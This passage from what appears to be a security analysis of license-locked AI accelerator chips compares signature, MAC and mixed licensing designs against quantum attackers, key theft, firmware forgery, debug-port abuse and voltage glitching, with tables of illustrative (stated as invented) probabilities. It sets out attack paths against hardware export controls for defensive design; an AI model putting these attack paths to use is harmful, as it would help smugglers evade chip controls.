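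The public key arrives with the firmware, so an attacker can get it from Nvidia's driver files without opening a chip. The processor presumably compares this key with something stored in the chip, because otherwise anyone could supply their own key and signature. Shor's algorithm would find the private key that matches Nvidia's public key, though this would take a larger quantum computer than breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. If an H100's firmware checked licenses with a 256-bit MAC, a quantum attacker could ignore the MAC and forge the firmware's RSA signature.

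Nvidia might be able to strengthen some of these checks after sale. The security processor loads further firmware, and a new version of that firmware might require a post-quantum signature on everything loaded after it. But the permanent startup program has to check the new version's signature first, and nobody can change the algorithm it uses. The kernel documentation doesn't specify that algorithm. If it is RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme, an attacker could forge the security processor's firmware and remove the stronger check.

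Gu and colleagues report that some boards have a separate security chip that also authenticates this firmware. Nvidia's H100 product brief, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation among that chip's functions. Revocation helps after a key is stolen, but it replaces only the key and leaves the algorithm unchanged.

Nvidia (2025) lists post-quantum secure boot and updates among the features of the ConnectX-9, a network card for AI data centers. Nvidia's user manual describes combining post-quantum and traditional cryptography, with a key in on-chip fuses. This is good evidence that Nvidia can build a post-quantum boot check, but not that its GPUs have one. Nvidia promotes hardware-level attestation for its Vera Rubin platform, and AMD (2026) promotes secure boot for its MI400 chips, but neither feature by itself implies protection against quantum computers.

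Before sale, a maker could leave a chip able to change its signature scheme later. In version 1.1 of Caliptra, according to the CHIPS Alliance, one fuse determines whether the chip checks firmware with ECDSA alone or with both ECDSA and LMS. For a later version, the CHIPS Alliance describes a setting that selects ML-DSA or LMS as the post-quantum scheme. If a maker left the older fuse writable, a chip could move from one signature to two after sale, but not back, because a fuse normally changes in only one direction. The chip would also need to have the LMS key in advance, and its owner would have to agree to the change.

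OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, has to support ECDSA together with SLH-DSA for secure boot, according to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-secure cryptography for updates to their proposed rule-enforcing processor. Either measure would stop an attacker from computing the firmware-signing key with a quantum computer, but the attacker could still steal the key.

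### A check that firmware can't reach

Forged firmware can't bypass a MAC check done by fixed circuits, provided the firmware can't read K_i or change the allowance. The wires from the antifuses should lead only to the MAC circuit, and the allowance should rise only after that circuit accepts a tag. Firmware could then only deliver licenses and receive the pass or fail result.

The H100 has a weaker form of this separation. Gu and colleagues report that only one engine on the chip can access its device identity key. But that engine is a small processor that runs firmware, so an attacker who ran forged firmware on it might be able to misuse the key.

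Debugging connections are another risk, because engineers use them to inspect parts of a chip that are normally hidden. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes a type of signing key that allows debugging but is valid only on chips in a development state. Without that restriction, a forged signature could open the debugging connection on a chip in use. Caliptra protects one kind of factory debugging with a secret value and stores the value's SHA-512 hash in fuses, so Shor's algorithm does not apply. For a licensing chip, the simplest protection would be to permanently cut off all debugging access to K_i before sale.

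Firmware may also control the chip's voltage and clock speed. A forger could use altered firmware to push these outside their normal range to try to cause errors in the MAC circuit, so the circuit needs its own protection against this.

### Reports and requests

An issuer that wants proof that an owner has used earlier licenses normally relies on a signed report from the chip. On the H100, a chain of five certificates links the key that signs the report to Nvidia's root certificate. A quantum attacker could compute one of the private keys Nvidia uses to certify chips and then certify any number of fake device keys, without having to compute each chip's private key. Several components of Nvidia's switch systems have the same exposure, since Nvidia lists 384-bit ECDSA for their reports.

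The issuer can prevent this by keeping its own list of every chip's public key and ignoring keys that aren't on it. The attacker would then need a separate calculation for each chip. For 10,000 chips with 256-bit keys, the fastest machine in the published estimates would take four to five months, and a machine that needs 41 days per key would take more than a thousand years.

A chip that shares a secret key K_i with the issuer can also report its highest license ID without signatures. The issuer sends a nonce, and the chip returns the nonce and the ID with a tag that only the chip and the issuer can make. They should derive separate keys from K_i for reports and licenses, for example HMAC(K_i, "report") and HMAC(K_i, "license"). With a single key, an owner might trick the chip into making a report whose tag also works as a license.

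If the issuer immediately approves license requests from pre-authorized chips, as Petrie suggests, an attacker could also get a genuine license by forging an approved owner's login, without knowing any license key. As with licenses stolen from the issuer's server, this wouldn't help a smuggler whose chips weren't on the approved list. The request would also leave a record, so when the real owner asked for the same license, the issuer would find that it had already sent it.

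A forged message from an official would do more harm. If a smuggler could impersonate the official who approves chips and add 10,000 device IDs to the list, the issuer's own machines would make valid licenses for all of them, even though no K_i had leaked.

Secret keys close one loophole in Petrie's signature blocks, where an approved owner can submit a smuggler's nonces as their own. With secret-key blocks, the issuer must know which block will receive the license so that it can use that block's key. If the owner submits a smuggler's nonce under the name of an approved block, the license fails on both chips, because the smuggler's chip has a different key and the owner's chip has a different nonce.

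The issuer's login and approval systems are much easier to fix than a chip's permanent startup program because the issuer can replace them at any time before a suitable quantum computer exists. The issuer must also turn off the old systems, since, as Cloudflare warns, attackers can exploit any vulnerable method that a system still accepts. An isolated data center that can't easily update its software might ask the issuer for an exception, which a forger could also use.

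### Requiring every check or accepting any

A designer could put both a signature and a MAC tag on each license. If the chip requires both, an attacker can't forge a license just by forging the signature or stealing the issuer's copy of K_i. The signature and the tag must each cover the whole license. If the signature left out the allowance, someone with K_i could enlarge the allowance on a genuine license and make a new tag.

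If the chip accepts either a secret-key license or a public-key signature, a forger can attack whichever is weaker. Few designers would allow this on purpose, but they might by accident. For example, a maker worried that the issuer could lose its database of chip keys might add an emergency mode in which a signature is enough. An attacker with a quantum computer would then use the emergency mode every time. The same problem arises if the chip reads which algorithm to use from the license file, because the forger writes that file.

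Petrie's mixed chip raises the same choice with more kinds of license. Suppose it has elliptic-curve, SLH-DSA and secret-key blocks. Suppose also that during the chips' working lives there is a 20% chance that a quantum computer forges the elliptic-curve signatures, a 5% chance that someone steals the SLH-DSA key, and a 5% chance that someone steals the secret keys. Finally, suppose there is a 1% chance for each kind of license that the issuer permanently loses the ability to make it. If all these events are independent, the results are:

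| Licenses the chip requires | Chance that a forger unlocks it | Chance that honest owners lose it |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.05% | 3% |
| Any two | 2.2% | 0.03% |
| Any one | 28% | 0.0001% |

These percentages are invented, but they show the burden that protection against forgery puts on honest owners. Requiring any two kinds of block looks like a good compromise, but it depends heavily on the three kinds being independent, and a careless key transfer would destroy that independence. If someone had recorded the secret keys in transit under elliptic-curve encryption, the same quantum computer could open two of the three kinds. The chance of unlocking a chip would then rise from 2.2% to about 20% if it requires any two, and from 0.05% to 1% if it requires all three.

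A rule that accepts any two also needs a circuit to count the votes. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar vote among three processors from different manufacturers, but they warn that adding processors may give a saboteur more ways to disable a chip through one of them. An attacker could also target the vote-counting circuit, and if the chip has only one, it is a single point of failure like the one Ansari criticizes in designs with one central enforcement processor.

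Petrie's own design has no vote, so whether a forger needs every kind of license depends on which parts of the chip each kind of block controls. Chip makers routinely switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip. If elliptic-curve blocks controlled 40% of the cores and other blocks controlled the rest, a quantum attacker might be able to run the 40% alone. Ten thousand chips running this way would do the work of about 4,000 fully working ones.

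Petrie recommends auditing the layout to check that several blocks control each path through the chip. For a mixed chip, auditors should also check that every path includes at least one block of each kind.

This makes the chip more fragile. If each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the chip needs them all, about 1% of chips will stop working. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects the usual tests for other chip components to reduce the risk. After a power cut, the owner also has to wait for the slowest kind of license.

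### What an attacker could unlock

The table shows which chips an attacker could unlock after each failure. It assumes the mixed chip has elliptic-curve, post-quantum and secret-key blocks on every path, and that each chip has its own secret keys. "Recorded key transfer" means someone recorded a transfer of K_i encrypted with RSA or elliptic-curve encryption and later decrypted it with a quantum computer.

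| Design | Quantum computer | Issuer's key stolen | One chip opened | Firmware-signing key forged | Recorded key transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve signature | All chips with that verification key | All chips with that verification key | That chip at most | All, if firmware checks the license | Doesn't apply |
| Post-quantum signature | None, unless firmware checks the license and has an RSA or elliptic-curve signature | All chips with that verification key | That chip at most | All, if firmware checks the license | Doesn't apply |
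| MAC in firmware | All, if the firmware has an RSA or elliptic-curve signature | All chips whose keys the thief has | That chip | All | All chips in the transfer |
| MAC in circuits | None | All chips whose keys the thief has | That chip | None, if firmware can't read K_i or reset the allowance | All chips in the transfer |
| Mixed blocks | Elliptic-curve blocks only; the chip stays locked | Only blocks that use the stolen key; the chip stays locked | That chip at most | None, under the same condition | Elliptic-curve and secret-key blocks; post-quantum blocks keep the chip locked |
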